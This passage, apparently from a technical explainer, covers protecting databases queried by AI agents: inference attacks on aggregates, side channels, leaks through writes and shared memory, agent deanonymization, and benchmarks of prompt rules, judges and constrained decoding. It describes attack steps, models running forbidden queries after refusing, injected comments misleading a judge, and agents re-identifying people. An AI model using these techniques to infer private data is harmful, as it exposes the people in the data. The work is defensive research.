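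One of their examples resembles the derivation of Dee's grade. The rule is that nobody may learn the names or ID numbers of students with learning disabilities. The attacker asks for the number of these students and the sum of their IDs, then for the average ID of all but the lowest-scoring student. If the sum is 46 for four students and the average for the other three is 11, those three IDs add up to 33, so the lowest-scoring student's ID is 46 − 33 = 13. Other attacks compare the results for students 1 to 9 with those for students 1 to 10, or subtract the list of students without a disability from the list of all students.

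Liu and colleagues used a larger model to generate 28,883 training examples from 2,000 artificial databases. Each example has one to three questions with their queries, and includes written reasoning about both safety and SQL. After training on these, each model practised on its own attempts, learning to prefer those with both the right safety verdict and the right query result. The test, ShieldSQL, has 540 cases that cover nine kinds of attack as well as harmless sessions. These are some of the results, in percent:

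| Model | Correct verdicts overall | Aggregate attacks caught | Harmless sessions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, untrained | 52.4 | 53.3 | 57.3 |
| Llama3-8B, trained | 84.6 | 80.0 | 84.3 |
| Llama3-70B | 64.8 | 6.7 | 97.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.3 | 46.7 | 88.3 |
| GPT-4o | 79.1 | 50.0 | 90.7 |

Without special training, even the larger models missed about half or more of the aggregate attacks. These models are old by now, and newer ones may well do better. Training helped the small model a lot, but it still missed one aggregate attack in five and refused about one harmless session in six. The percentages suggest that the test included only about 30 aggregate attacks.

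ShieldSQL is also a favourable test, because the researchers produced it with the same method as the training data. On SecureSQL, an earlier benchmark based on two public collections of questions and SQL queries, training raised Llama3-8B's accuracy only from 54.9 to 64.4 percent. The approach relies on the model to decide what a user may learn, so it can't guarantee protection against an attack that the model hasn't learned to recognize.

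Liu and colleagues also compared their method with differential privacy. They scored it zero for accuracy on harmless questions, because a noisy answer doesn't match the exact one. This is a harsh measure, since it counts an answer of 501 as a failure when the exact answer is 500. The noise they measured fit the theory closely. On SecureSQL, with correct SQL, the average error was 10.08 for an ε of 0.1 and 1.04 for an ε of 1.

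### When an agent does the asking

The arithmetic behind these attacks is decades old, but carrying them out used to take some knowledge and a lot of patience. With a general tracker, an attacker needs two queries to find the total for everyone and two more for each person, so finding the salaries of 10,000 employees takes 20,002 queries. An agent can write a short program to send them all and do the subtraction. It can also set up the larger calculation for a Dinur–Nissim attack. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) lists this among the risks specific to agents that analyse data, because ordinary access control can miss a leak that builds up over many legitimate queries.

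An agent may also combine permitted results to infer private data without anyone intending an attack. Suppose Ana asks how the others in her AI course did. A helpful agent fetches the average, notices that the course has only one other student, and tells her that Dee got 60. A person reading the same three views might not have made that inference.

A limit on the number of queries would slow down a tracker, but it wouldn't protect Dee, whose grade can be inferred with only three. The system could instead refuse a query if the answer, combined with what the agent already knows, would complete the inference. *Secure Databases* (1979) criticized the protection mechanisms of its day for not keeping track of the information they had already given out. Blockaid keeps such a history, but uses it only to allow more queries. Guarnieri uses the term inference control for mechanisms that prevent users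 from combining answers with outside knowledge to infer protected information. He developed one called Angerona, which also accounts for the fact that some facts make others more probable.

For Dee's grade, the result would depend on the order of the queries. If the agent has already fetched the class list and the course average, the query for Ana's own grade completes the inference. The system would have to refuse that query, which would achieve nothing because Ana already knows her grade. It therefore has to treat Ana's grade as known to her from the start and withhold the AI average from her. The administrator can achieve the same more simply by leaving such small courses out of V3.

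## What can leak although every query passes the check?

Leaving small courses out of V3 protects Dee's grade, but even carefully chosen views restrict only the answers to queries. Zhang and colleagues' theorem assumes that the program works for one user, only reads, and can't exploit side channels, which are signals other than the answer. The theorem also doesn't cover where the program's response goes next or what its recipient already knows. An agent can go beyond all of these limits without sending a forbidden query.

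### Functions that run too early

A SQL query describes a result, and the database's optimizer decides in what order to do the work. Suppose Ana's agent asks for her own grades and uses a function to filter them. V1 contains all the rows the query needs, so the checker allows it. But the database may call the function on every row of Grades before discarding the other students' rows. If the function records its inputs, it leaks everyone's grades, even though the query returns only Ana's.

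Error messages can reveal hidden data in a similar way. If a division or conversion fails on another student's row, the message shows that a row exists with a value that causes the failure.

Kabra, Ramamurthy and Sudarshan (2006) studied such leaks in *Redundancy and information leakage in fine-grained access control*. Their patent, *Fine-grained access control in a database by preventing information leakage* (2010), describes a remedy called a safe query plan. Both works concern databases that filter rows. A checker that runs permitted queries unchanged has the same problem, except that the conditions in the agent's query take the place of the filter.

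A function is unsafe if it may reveal its inputs, either directly or through an error. The database could run all unsafe functions last, but this can be slow if a function would have removed most of the rows early on. Running a function earlier can leak information even if the user may see all its inputs. Suppose a user may see every employee's name but only some medical records. A query joins the two tables, keeps the rows with a certain disease and passes the names to a function. If the database checks the right to see the records last, the function receives the name of everyone with the disease. Although the user may see all these names, the function can reveal that people have the disease even when the user may not see their medical records.

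The correct rule is that a plan is safe if every step that calls an unsafe function receives only authorized intermediate results. An intermediate result is authorized if the database could compute all of it from the authorized views alone. If a subquery with an unsafe function runs once for each row of an outer query, those outer rows must be authorized too. In Ana's case, the function may run on her own rows of Grades, which are the contents of V1, but not on the whole table.

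This checks the validity of every intermediate result that the optimizer considers, which could take a lot of computation. Kabra and colleagues therefore mark the authorized views at the start, then mark any result that the optimizer has found a way to compute from marked inputs. They prove that an optimizer that explores its whole search space marks every authorized result it generates. The optimizer can then choose the most efficient safe plan.

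A database can add versions of built-in operations, such as division, that return NULL instead of an error. It first filters rows with a weaker condition that uses these versions and keeps every row the original condition would keep. It applies the original condition once only authorized rows remain.

Few organizations can change their database's optimizer, and a driver like Blockaid can't choose the query plan. But the driver can refuse queries that call any function outside a list of harmless ones, and replace detailed error messages with a fixed one. A fixed message still reveals that something failed, so the driver should also refuse conditions that can fail on some value, or rewrite them to return NULL. Storing copies of the views' contents and running the rewritten query on those is more thorough, because the copies don't contain the hidden rows. Ordinary views don't achieve this, because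 the optimizer replaces them with their definitions.

### Running time

A permitted query can take longer because of rows that it reads but doesn't return. Stored copies of the views help here too, because the work then depends almost entirely on data the user is allowed to see. Without them, the driver can delay each result, for example until the next full second, which hides small differences in running time but not large ones. Random delays protect less well, because an agent can repeat a query and average the times, as it can with noisy counts. The driver should also withhold query plans and execution statistics, which often include row counts.

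The checker's running time reveals little about hidden rows, since the checker bases its decision on the query, the policy and the trace. But if users share a cache of decision templates, a fast verdict suggests that someone has already sent a query of the same form. To limit this leak, an administrator can fill the cache in advance with templates for common queries or give each user a separate cache.

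### What a write can reveal

Most of the theory of query checking covers only reads. *Strong and Provably Secure Database Access Control* (Guarnieri, Marinovic and Basin, 2016) points out that earlier research implicitly assumes an attacker who sends only `SELECT` commands. A few papers state explicitly that they don't support updates, while others ignore what an attacker can learn from updates.

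Writes can reveal data because they change what the views show. Suppose the university lets students enrol through the assistant. Ana's agent adds her to the OS course, and V2 now shows her the class list, which includes Ben. The agent can then remove her from the course. Every step was permitted, yet the views hid Ben's registration from Ana until the agent enrolled her.

A university might not mind, since anyone who enrols is allowed to see the class list. It would be more serious in a hospital where doctors are allowed to read the files of their assigned patients and an agent can change the assignments. The administrator should identify which tables determine what each view shows, and keep the agent from writing to them unless that access is intended.

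A failed write can also reveal data. Suppose a teaching assistant may enter grades but not read them. Since a student can have only one grade per course, an attempt to enter a second one fails, and the teaching assistant learns from the error that the student already has a grade.

Triggers can leak data even without an attacker. A trigger is code that the database runs automatically after a change, often with the administrator's rights. In an example from Guarnieri and colleagues, who built the DAISY monitor, Alice likes a book review by her friend Carl. A trigger then copies the review's score into a public table of statistics, where Bob reads it, although he isn't allowed to see Carl's reviews. DAISY detects this leak by generating code that imitates the trigger and tracking the data through that code.

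Changes to permissions are also writes. In some databases, a user who is allowed to read a table but not to grant others access to it can create a view of the table and grant access to the view instead.

Guarnieri, Marinovic and Basin tried five attacks of these kinds on six database systems. No system stopped either of the two attacks that leaked data through constraints and triggers. PostgreSQL also failed to stop any of the three that made unauthorized changes to data or permissions. The versions they tested are more than ten years old, but duplicate-row errors are a normal part of SQL, so newer versions probably still reveal that a row exists.

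#### A proof for a stronger attacker

They then built a mechanism for an attacker who can insert and delete rows, create views and triggers, and grant or revoke permissions. The attacker also knows the policy and the definitions of all views and triggers. The mechanism has to guarantee two properties:

- **Database integrity:** the policy authorizes every change that the system carries out.
- **Data confidentiality:** anything the attacker can infer about the data is also true in every other sequence of events that would look the same to the attacker.

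The second property extends determinacy from a single database state to a whole history of commands. To enforce it, the mechanism works out before an insertion what the user would learn if the insertion succeeded and what the user would learn if a constraint blocked it. It also checks whether the change could reveal anything through a view the user can read. If the user isn't entitled to all of this information, the mechanism refuses the insertion. It also checks the condition and the action of any trigger the command sets off.

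Guarnieri, Marinovic and Basin prove that the mechanism guarantees both properties. When the command, policy, views and triggers are fixed, its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the database, and many processors can share the work. Their prototype stopped all five attacks and took less than a second on databases of up to 100,000 rows. The mechanism refuses some harmless commands, which is unavoidable because the exact problem is undecidable. The proof assumes that users don't collude, and it ignores what an attacker could learn from running times. It also doesn't cover aggregates such as V3.

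It also can't distinguish an intended disclosure from an accidental one, so it would probably refuse Ana's enrolment in OS because of what V2 would then show her. The researchers suggest adding explicit exceptions to the definition for disclosures that the administrator wants.

An agent that only answers questions doesn't need to change the database, so the administrator can give it a read-only account that can't create functions, views or triggers. If an agent has to make changes, a few fixed procedures, such as "enrol" and "drop", are easier to review than arbitrary SQL. The checker should start a new trace after each change so that it doesn't rely on stale answers.

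### Results that outlive their query

The checker has no control over an answer once the agent has it. This matters most when agents for different people share a memory, which organizations use to avoid computing the same result twice.

*Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (Sangaraju and Vissa, 2026) gives the example of a finance agent that uses customers' incomes to compile a list of 12,400 high-value customers. The list contains only customer numbers, so nothing marks it as sensitive, and the shared memory later returns it to a marketing agent that has no right to see incomes. Every query was permitted, but marketing now knows something about those customers' incomes.

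To prevent this, Sangaraju and Vissa propose storing each result with its lineage, a record of the tables, columns and filters that produced it. When an agent requests a result, a gate checks whether the agent is allowed to read every sensitive column in the lineage. If not, the gate tries the next most recent result with the same name. If no stored result passes, the agent has to compute a new one within its own permissions. Sangaraju and Vissa prove that, if the lineage is complete, no agent receives a result derived from a sensitive column it is not allowed to read.

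They compared the gate with an ordinary shared memory in a simulation of several departments:

| | Small artificial database | TPC-H benchmark database |
|---|---|---|
| Leak rate without the gate | 18.8% | 25.5% |
| Leak rate with the gate | 0% | 0% |
| Reuse of stored results without the gate | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| Reuse of stored results with the gate | 82.6% | 81.5% |

The leak rates without the gate depend on the invented workload, and the zero rates with it follow from the proof. The measured overhead is therefore the most useful result. With the gate, about 13 or 14 more requests in every hundred needed a new computation, and the check took at most 13.8 microseconds.

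Data can also leak when the lineage is incomplete. In tests with only half the columns recorded, the leak rates were 16.3% and 10.3%. They fell to zero once the record was at least 75% complete for the small database and 90% for TPC-H. A parser can extract the columns from each query on its way to the database, so that the record doesn't depend on the agent's own account. A trial of this method with a real agent produced no leaks, but it included only nine requests.

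The parser can miss a column that a view or a stored procedure hides. Sangaraju and Vissa treat a result as fully sensitive if extraction fails, so they expect such gaps to cause unnecessary refusals rather than leaks. This works only if the system notices the failure. A query on a view called `customer_summary` may parse without errors, and the record then looks complete even though it omits income.

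An organization that already has a validity checker could store each query with its result and, before giving the result to another person, test the query against that person's views. This would be more precise than a list of columns. A gate that hides the grade column from Ana would also withhold a stored course average, but the checker would release it because V3 allows it. Nobody appears to have tested this combination.

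#### Keeping users apart

Personal details need stricter separation than shared business figures. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports on experiments in which a memory shared between users returned one user's entries to another. Any of three changes stopped this: splitting the memory by user, filtering entries by owner before retrieval, or checking who owned the retrieved text before using it.

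Labeling the entries doesn't reliably stop the model from mixing them up. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), agents received several users' preferences, each marked with its owner. Their instructions gave the current user's preferences priority, but the agents sometimes followed someone else's anyway, for example by adopting another programmer's naming convention. These mistakes were fairly harmless, but a model could mix up grades in the same way.

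*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, proposes the rule that writing something to shared memory must never silently widen the group of people who can see it.

### Rules about where data may go

Some data are safe to read but not to use for every purpose. The registrar's agent may read every grade at the university, but it shouldn't publish the average of a two-person course in a newsletter. A validity check under the registrar's views would pass the query that computes this average, because the check doesn't consider where the result goes.

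*Data Flow Control* proposes a language for such rules. If the newsletter takes its figures from a table, the administrator could write:

```
SOURCE Grades SINK Newsletter
CONSTRAINT COUNT(DISTINCT Grades.student) >= 10
ON FAIL REMOVE
```

The rule applies whenever a command copies data from Grades into Newsletter. The database leaves out any new row that draws on the grades of fewer than ten students. If the rule used `KILL` instead of `REMOVE`, the whole command would fail.

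The language is based on provenance, which records the input rows behind each output row. For instance, the average of 80 for the AI course comes from Ana's 100 and Dee's 60. An optimizer can compute the same result in different ways, such as by adding up values before or after a join, and this changes the recorded derivation. In one example, counting the rows in the derivation gives four under one plan and three under another. Rules therefore refer only to the combinations of input rows behind a result, which don't depend on the plan.

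Recording provenance in full can make a query thousands of times slower. A program called Passant avoids this by adding the rule to the query itself. For the newsletter, the result is essentially:

```sql
INSERT INTO Newsletter
SELECT course, AVG(grade)
FROM Grades
GROUP BY course
HAVING COUNT(DISTINCT student) >= 10
```

On the TPC-H benchmark, Passant's overhead averaged about zero across five database systems. One query slowed down noticeably on DuckDB because Passant had to turn an `EXISTS` condition into a join. In a separate test with 1,000 updates, 30 percent of them forbidden, Passant and GPT-5.2 both made every decision correctly, but Passant was about a hundred times faster.

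*Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test for language models. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had to judge whether queries broke simple rules, such as an average quantity below 30. The models scored only 0.4 on F1, which accounts for both missed violations and false alarms and has a perfect score of 1. They saw the query and the first 100 rows of the result, which may not have been enough to calculate the average, whereas a database that applies the rule while running the query has all the rows.

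Passant doesn't support negation or rules that span several queries, so it can't stop an agent from subtracting one permitted total from another. It also can't monitor what happens outside the database. If the registrar's agent reads the grades and puts them in an email, the query has no destination table that a rule could apply to.

*Environment Steering* (2026) extends the method to an agent's actions. The software around the agent records its steps as tables and treats each proposed action as a write that a rule can block. One rule stops the agent from revealing any private data except its own user's. If an action breaks a rule, the software returns an explanation and the agent can try again.

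Ang and colleagues list tool calls, prompt construction, memory updates, file writes and network traffic as other places for such checks. They describe tracking data through a model's summaries as an open problem, so an agent that prepares public text should receive only the finished averages.

### Facts from outside the database

Suppose the university gives researchers a view of all grades that replaces each student's name with a birth date and a home town. If two students swapped names, the view would look the same, so a checker would correctly conclude that the view doesn't determine whose grades are whose. But a local newspaper may have published the name and birthday of the only student at the university from a small town. Any researcher who has read the article can find that student's grades. A test that compares possible databases can't rule this out, because the article isn't in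 any of them.

Identifying someone this way doesn't take much information. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) cites a finding from 2000 that postcode, sex and date of birth single out about 87 percent of people in the United States. Agents are good at this kind of matching. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) repeated a well-known test on anonymous Netflix film ratings. With the least information about each person, agents identified 79.2 percent of them, compared with 56.0 percent for an older matching method. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) used ordinary web-search tools to link six of 24 anonymized interviews with scientists to specific publications.

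Wen and Li measured the risk with 822 artificial interviews, each based on the public profile of a real person. The best five of the 15 model set-ups they tested each identified 47 to 48 percent of the people. The rate would probably be lower for ordinary students, because everyone in the test had a public web page and the models were told to identify them. Three models identified 15 to 28 percent without searching the web, so blocking web access doesn't eliminate the risk.

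Deleting names and other proper nouns didn't help much. In a sample of interviews that the models had identified, at least one model still succeeded in 85.3 percent of cases. Telling the models to respect privacy reduced their accuracy from 75.1 to 21.6 percent. But in 37 percent of the replies that withheld the name, the agent had already found it during its search. An organization therefore has to inspect what an agent retrieves as well as what it says. Free-text columns, such as tutors' comments, need particular care because they contain the same kind of clues as an interview.

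The administrator can make identification harder by coarsening the data, for example by giving a birth year instead of a date and a region instead of a town, until every combination matches at least a set number of students. Anyone who knows which public facts matter, such as the contents of a student directory, can add them to the checker as another view and test whether the combination reveals a name. This test covers only the facts somebody thought to add. For statistics, differential privacy is stronger because it limits how much one person's data can affect the results, and that limit holds whatever the reader already knows.

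An organization that uses agents can also assign the two halves of the match to different agents. An agent that reads individual records should not have web search, and an agent that searches the web should receive only results that the university would be willing to publish. If one agent needs both record access and web search, its software should check each search before sending it, because the search terms can disclose a student's details to an outside company.

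## How do restrictions written in the prompt compare?

The university's three views take ten lines of SQL. An administrator could express nearly the same policy in one English sentence and put it in the agent's standing instructions: "Students may see their own grades, the class lists of their own courses and the average grade of each course, but nobody else's grades." The model would then decide whether to answer each request, and the university would need neither views nor a checker.

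Besides writing the rule in the prompt, developers can apply it on the model's side in three ways. They can have a second model judge each query before it runs, or train the model on examples of requests it should refuse. The software that runs the model can also prevent it from writing the names of forbidden columns, a technique called constrained decoding. Prompt rules, model judges and refusal training all depend on a model's judgement, so nothing else stops a forbidden query if the model is wrong. Constrained decoding blocks forbidden columns regardless of the model's judgement, but how the query uses the permitted columns still depends on the model.

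### A model alone and a model with a judge

Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, compared several of these methods. They started from Spider and BIRD, two public collections of databases with English questions and matching SQL. For each database they defined four roles, from one that may read everything to one that may read only a few harmless tables and columns. A program labelled each question for each role according to whether the role could see the tables and columns needed to answer it.

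In the single-model setting, the model received the question, the table definitions and the user's permissions. It had to write the SQL or reply "Access Denied". In the other setting, the model wrote SQL without seeing any permissions. A judge, GPT-4o-mini, then received the SQL, the user and the policy, listed the columns that the query used, and allowed or denied it. These are the F1 scores for refusals, which combine both kinds of error:

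| Model that writes the SQL | Spider, alone | Spider, with judge | BIRD, alone | BIRD, with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.82 |

All four models score nearly the same with a judge, presumably because the same judge makes the decision each time. A judge isn't always an advantage, though, since GPT-4o-mini did better without one on both collections when the prompts included worked examples.

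Going by the paper's definitions of its detailed figures, GPT-4o-mini answered 29 percent of the forbidden requests on Spider by itself and 14 percent with the judge. About 9 percent of its refusals were wrong without the judge and 11 percent with it. On BIRD, the judge reduced wrongly answered requests from 24 to 5 percent, and wrong refusals from 35 to 23 percent of all refusals.

The two error rates may be mislabeled. In a breakdown by policy length, one row implies that the system let through only 2.6 percent of forbidden requests, but the same row gives a false-permission rate of 33 percent. The figures would be consistent if the researchers had calculated that row for permissions instead of refusals. If the main results have the same problem, the rates for false permissions and false refusals are swapped. The judge would still have helped, but the figures would have different implications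 for safety.

The choice of judge strongly affected the results. When Llama or Mistral judged GPT-4o-mini's queries on Spider, nearly half of all refusals were wrong. Performance also fell with longer policies. When GPT-4o-mini both wrote and judged the queries, F1 on BIRD fell from 0.90 for policies of about 2,700 characters to 0.69 for those of about 22,700. A large organization could plausibly need a policy that long to list permissions for its many users and tables.

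Klisura and colleagues also found that small models sometimes replied "Access Denied" and then wrote the forbidden query. If the surrounding software runs any SQL it finds in a reply, it will run that query despite the refusal.

#### Judging a rule about values

Judging a query is harder when the rule concerns the data and not just column names. In the test by Ang and colleagues, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 judged 13 TPC-H queries, taking 0.8 to 2.2 seconds each time, and scored only 0.4 on F1. The test used five runs per query and gave the models between one and 32 rules to check at once, according to *Data Flow Control*. Ang and colleagues report only the combined score, so it isn't clear whether the models mostly allowed forbidden queries or refused harmless ones.

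A more capable judge model wouldn't necessarily do better, because the judges saw only the first 100 rows of each result. Giving the judge every row would help, but it would then have to read all the data the rule is meant to control.

### Newer models on harder databases

Fei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, tested 13 models, most of them newer. They extended Spider, BIRD and LiveSQLBench, which imitates work on company databases and includes commands that change data. A language model generated plausible roles for each of the 53 databases, and four people with database experience reviewed the roles. This produced 21,502 combinations of a role and a request. Each model received the role's permissions in its prompt, with no examples, and had to write SQL or refuse.

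The following percentages are shares of all requests, both permitted and forbidden. "Violation" means the model wrote SQL for a request it should have refused, or used a forbidden column when answering a permitted one.

| Model | Spider: violations | Spider: false refusals | BIRD: violations | BIRD: false refusals | LiveSQLBench: violations | LiveSQLBench: false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
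| GPT-5 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 10.5 | 0.7 | 17.8 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 1.8 | 13.3 | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 2.1 | 2.4 | 8.8 | 1.4 | 26.8 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, coding | 33.6 | 0.6 | 49.9 | 0.1 | 45.2 | 2.8 |
| Snowflake-R1-7B | 48.7 | 0.1 | 65.1 | 0.1 | 82.0 | 0.3 |

The permissions had almost no effect on Snowflake's model, which specializes in writing SQL. Its violation rate on Spider was slightly higher than the share of requests that were forbidden, about 47 percent. Sometimes it reached the right conclusion in its written reasoning but still produced a query. The reasoning variant of DeepSeek V3.2 did far better than the coding variant, at least on Spider and BIRD.

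The false refusal rates are low partly because they are percentages of all requests, not just the permitted ones. Only about a quarter of the LiveSQLBench requests were permitted, so Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of 8.6 percent means it refused roughly a third of the permitted requests.

The violation rates, however, overstate how much data would leak. On BIRD, GPT-5-mini committed an average of 194 violations in 1,534 requests. In 126 of these, it used only columns that the role was allowed to see, even though they weren't enough to answer the question. The user would probably have received a wrong answer, but no forbidden data. The model used real forbidden columns in about 69 requests, or 4.5 percent of the total.

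Leaving forbidden columns out of the prompt, so that the model doesn't know their names, reduced violations for most of the five models that Fei and colleagues tested this way, but raised them from 12.7 to 26.8 percent for GPT-5-mini. That model guessed the names of real forbidden columns more than twice as often as it had used them when the prompt listed them. It also answered more forbidden questions using whatever columns it was given. Perhaps a capable model is more likely to refuse when the prompt shows that the right column exists and is off limits.

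Adding two to six worked examples to the prompt didn't help reliably either. It improved one model, made another worse and hardly affected GPT-5-mini.

### Training a model to refuse

Developers can also train a model on thousands of requests paired with the right response, which is either a query or a refusal. Klisura and colleagues trained Mistral 7B this way on databases from Spider. It reached an F1 of 0.93 on new requests from Spider, better than any of their combinations of a model and a judge, but only 0.66 on BIRD, which it had not trained on.

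Fei and colleagues found that training reduced violations mostly by making models refuse more of everything:

| Model and test collection | Violations, before and after | False refusals, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-SQLCoder-8B, Spider | 50.4% → 5.6% | 0% → 20.4% |
| Llama3-SQLCoder-8B, BIRD | 66.2% → 13.9% | 0% → 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, LiveSQLBench | 59.4% → 9.4% | 1.1% → 15.8% |

These figures are again shares of all requests. Roughly half of the requests on Spider were permitted, so the trained Llama model refused nearly 40 percent of the permitted requests. On LiveSQLBench, the trained Qwen model refused about two thirds of the permitted requests. Fei and colleagues conclude that an organization might have to train a model separately for each database, and perhaps keep a different version for each role.

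Liu and colleagues' models, which learned to notice inference attacks, are another example of refusal training. In both cases, training changes how likely a model is to refuse, but the model can still write a forbidden query.

### Making forbidden columns impossible to write

A language model writes text in tokens, each of which is a word or part of one. At each step, the model scores every possible next token, and the software picks one according to these scores. Constrained decoding changes the scores before the software picks. Setting a token's score to minus infinity makes its probability zero, so the model can't write it.

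Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL*, apply this to access rules. The administrator gives each column one of four labels:

- **Public:** queries may use the column anywhere.
- **Condition only:** the column may appear in joins and filters, but not in the output.
- **Aggregate only:** the column may appear only inside `COUNT`, `SUM` or `AVG`.
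- **Hidden:** queries may not use the column at all.

Suppose the university labels `grade` as aggregate only and the other columns as public. Ana asks for everyone's grades in databases, and the model has written `SELECT student,` so far. The software tracks the grammar of the unfinished query, so it can determine that a column in this position would be part of the output. It blocks `grade` but allows `AVG`. If the model writes `AVG(`, the next column will be inside an aggregate, so the software allows `grade` again. If no permitted column fits, the software discards the query and refuses the request.

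Miyamoto and colleagues compared this with other methods on Spider and BIRD, after labelling the columns with a program. They also ran Claude Opus 4.5, but only with prompts, because constrained decoding needs access to the scores inside the model. In the retry setting, a program looked for violations, told the model which columns it had misused, and let it try again up to three times. These are results on Spider, in percent:

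| Model and method | All requests: query broke the rule | Permitted questions: got a permitted query | Permitted questions: got the right result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, prompt | 30.7 | 74.3 | 58.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, prompt and judge | 13.0 | 42.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, constrained decoding | 0 | 89.0 | 47.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompt | 20.4 | 84.5 | 69.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompt and retries | 0.5 | 94.2 | 76.9 |

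Constrained decoding eliminated violations on all three open models and on BIRD, as its design guarantees. It also refused few permitted questions, but nearly half of the queries Qwen wrote for those questions gave the wrong result. When the decoder blocks the column a question needs, the model may use another column instead of stopping, so the query answers a different question. This could mislead Ana as much as a silent row filter would, unless the agent explains that it has changed the question.

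The 20.4 percent figure for Claude Opus 4.5 probably makes prompt rules look worse than they are. The prompt allowed the models to output only SQL or a refusal, with no reasoning. Klisura and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's F1 fell from 0.83 to 0.74 when they removed the written reasoning. Fei and colleagues, using their own rules on Spider, measured a violation rate of only 4.9 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

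For an organization that uses a strong commercial model, retries are the most interesting result. With them, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged only 1.23 calls per question and gave far more correct results than any open model with constrained decoding. The remaining violation rate of 0.5 percent comes from queries that still broke a rule after the last attempt. The software could already detect violations, so it could presumably have refused those queries and brought the rate to zero. That would be a fixed check outside the model, with a simpler rule than a set of views.

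### What the benchmarks leave out

Most of these experiments ask whether a query uses a forbidden table or column. The university's policy can't be expressed this way, because Ana's grade and Ben's are in the same column. Under the label "aggregate only", Ana can't list her own grades, although V1 allows it. But her agent can run this query:

```sql
SELECT AVG(grade)
FROM Grades
WHERE student = 'Ben' AND course = 'DB'
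```

The query uses `grade` only inside an average, so constrained decoding allows it. But the average covers a single row, so the result is Ben's grade, 70. A validity check rejects the query because Ana's views don't determine the answer. A leak rate of zero therefore means only that no query broke the column rules. Miyamoto and colleagues say that their guarantee doesn't cover inference from several queries, and that their method supports only basic SQL. For example, it doesn't support `CASE` expressions or unions.

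Fei and colleagues also explicitly exclude inference from permitted data. Their example is a user who may not see salaries but calculates them from hourly wages and hours worked. By this standard, Ana's agent would break no rule by working out Dee's 60 from the course average.

A small experiment with 298 cases did test rules about rows, such as limiting a role to one department. GPT-5 violated the rules in 2.2 percent of these cases and wrongly refused 9.2 percent. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 2.8 and 9.9 percent. These results are more relevant to a rule like V1, but they come from only five databases.

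The labels can also be too strict. Fei and colleagues treat a request as forbidden if the reference query uses a forbidden column, even if another query could answer the question from permitted data. If Ana may read V3 but not Grades and asks for the university's overall average, a benchmark built this way would count a refusal as correct. A view-based checker with a rule for combining averages would allow the request.

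The three SQL benchmarks also use ordinary questions, so their error rates don't show what happens when someone tries to manipulate the model. A planted instruction can override a prompt rule, because the model receives both as text. A judge that sees only the SQL and the policy is less exposed to such instructions. But an attacker could still get the writing model to include a comment such as "the registrar has approved this query", so the software should at least remove comments before the judge reads the SQL. Text constants in the query can carry the same message and are harder to remove.

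### The methods side by side

The last column of this table describes a checker like Blockaid.

| | Prompt rule | Model judge | Refusal training | Constrained decoding | View-based check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | None | None | None | No forbidden use of a column in any single query | The answers reveal nothing that the views don't |
| Effect of hostile text in the input | Can override the rule | Can mislead the judge if it reaches the SQL | Can override the training | Can't unblock a column | Can't change the verdict |
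| New kinds of query | Accepts any; more errors on complex ones | Accepts any; more errors with long policies | Much weaker on unfamiliar databases | Refuses SQL it doesn't support | Refuses what it can't prove safe |
| False refusals | Few on simple databases, many on hard ones | Depends heavily on the judge | Many | Few, but the query may answer a different question | None in Blockaid's web tests; unmeasured for agents |
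| Cost | A slightly longer prompt | A second model call per query | Training, perhaps for each database | Up to 10% more tokens; needs control of the model | Solver time for new kinds of query |
| Writing the rule | A few sentences | A few sentences or a list of permissions | Thousands of labelled examples | One label per column | SQL views, which take expertise |

The guarantee in the last column holds only if the administrator wrote the right views and the checker works as designed. Constrained decoding also needs correct software, and it protects the data only if all SQL passes through the decoder. If an agent can run Python code that builds a query, the model can assemble a forbidden column name from harmless pieces.

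### What a prompt can do that a view cannot

Views define which data a user may see, but not what the user may do with them. Suppose a tutor may read all the grades in her course, but the university wants her agent to look at them only when a student has asked for advice. Whether a query is appropriate then depends on a conversation that the database has no record of. A prompt can state this rule in one sentence, and a good model will probably follow it most of the time. If the model breaks the rule, the tutor sees a grade she was already allowed to see.

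Prompts can also handle rules that are incomplete or vague. Klisura and colleagues point out that their benchmark uses clearly defined permissions, whereas the rules in real organizations often overlap or leave gaps. For example, "Be careful with the records of students who are in a dispute with the university" is a useful instruction in a prompt, but someone would have to decide exactly what it means before turning it into a view.

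A system can combine a fixed check with a model's judgement. *Environment Steering* gives the example of a coding agent that must not publish files containing secret keys. A fixed program stops every attempt to publish a file and finds the text that the agent read from it. A language model then decides only whether the text contains a key. The model can get this wrong, but it can't skip the check.

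Such rules seem to help against hostile text too. *Environment Steering* reports that on four benchmarks for agent safety, its method cut the rate of successful attacks from 30–74 percent to 0.2–14 percent and raised task success by up to 12.7 percent. A model drafted most of the rules and people checked them, so mistakes in the rules may explain some of the remaining attacks. The benchmarks cover purchases, emails and files more than SQL, so they are weak evidence of how well a model judges queries.

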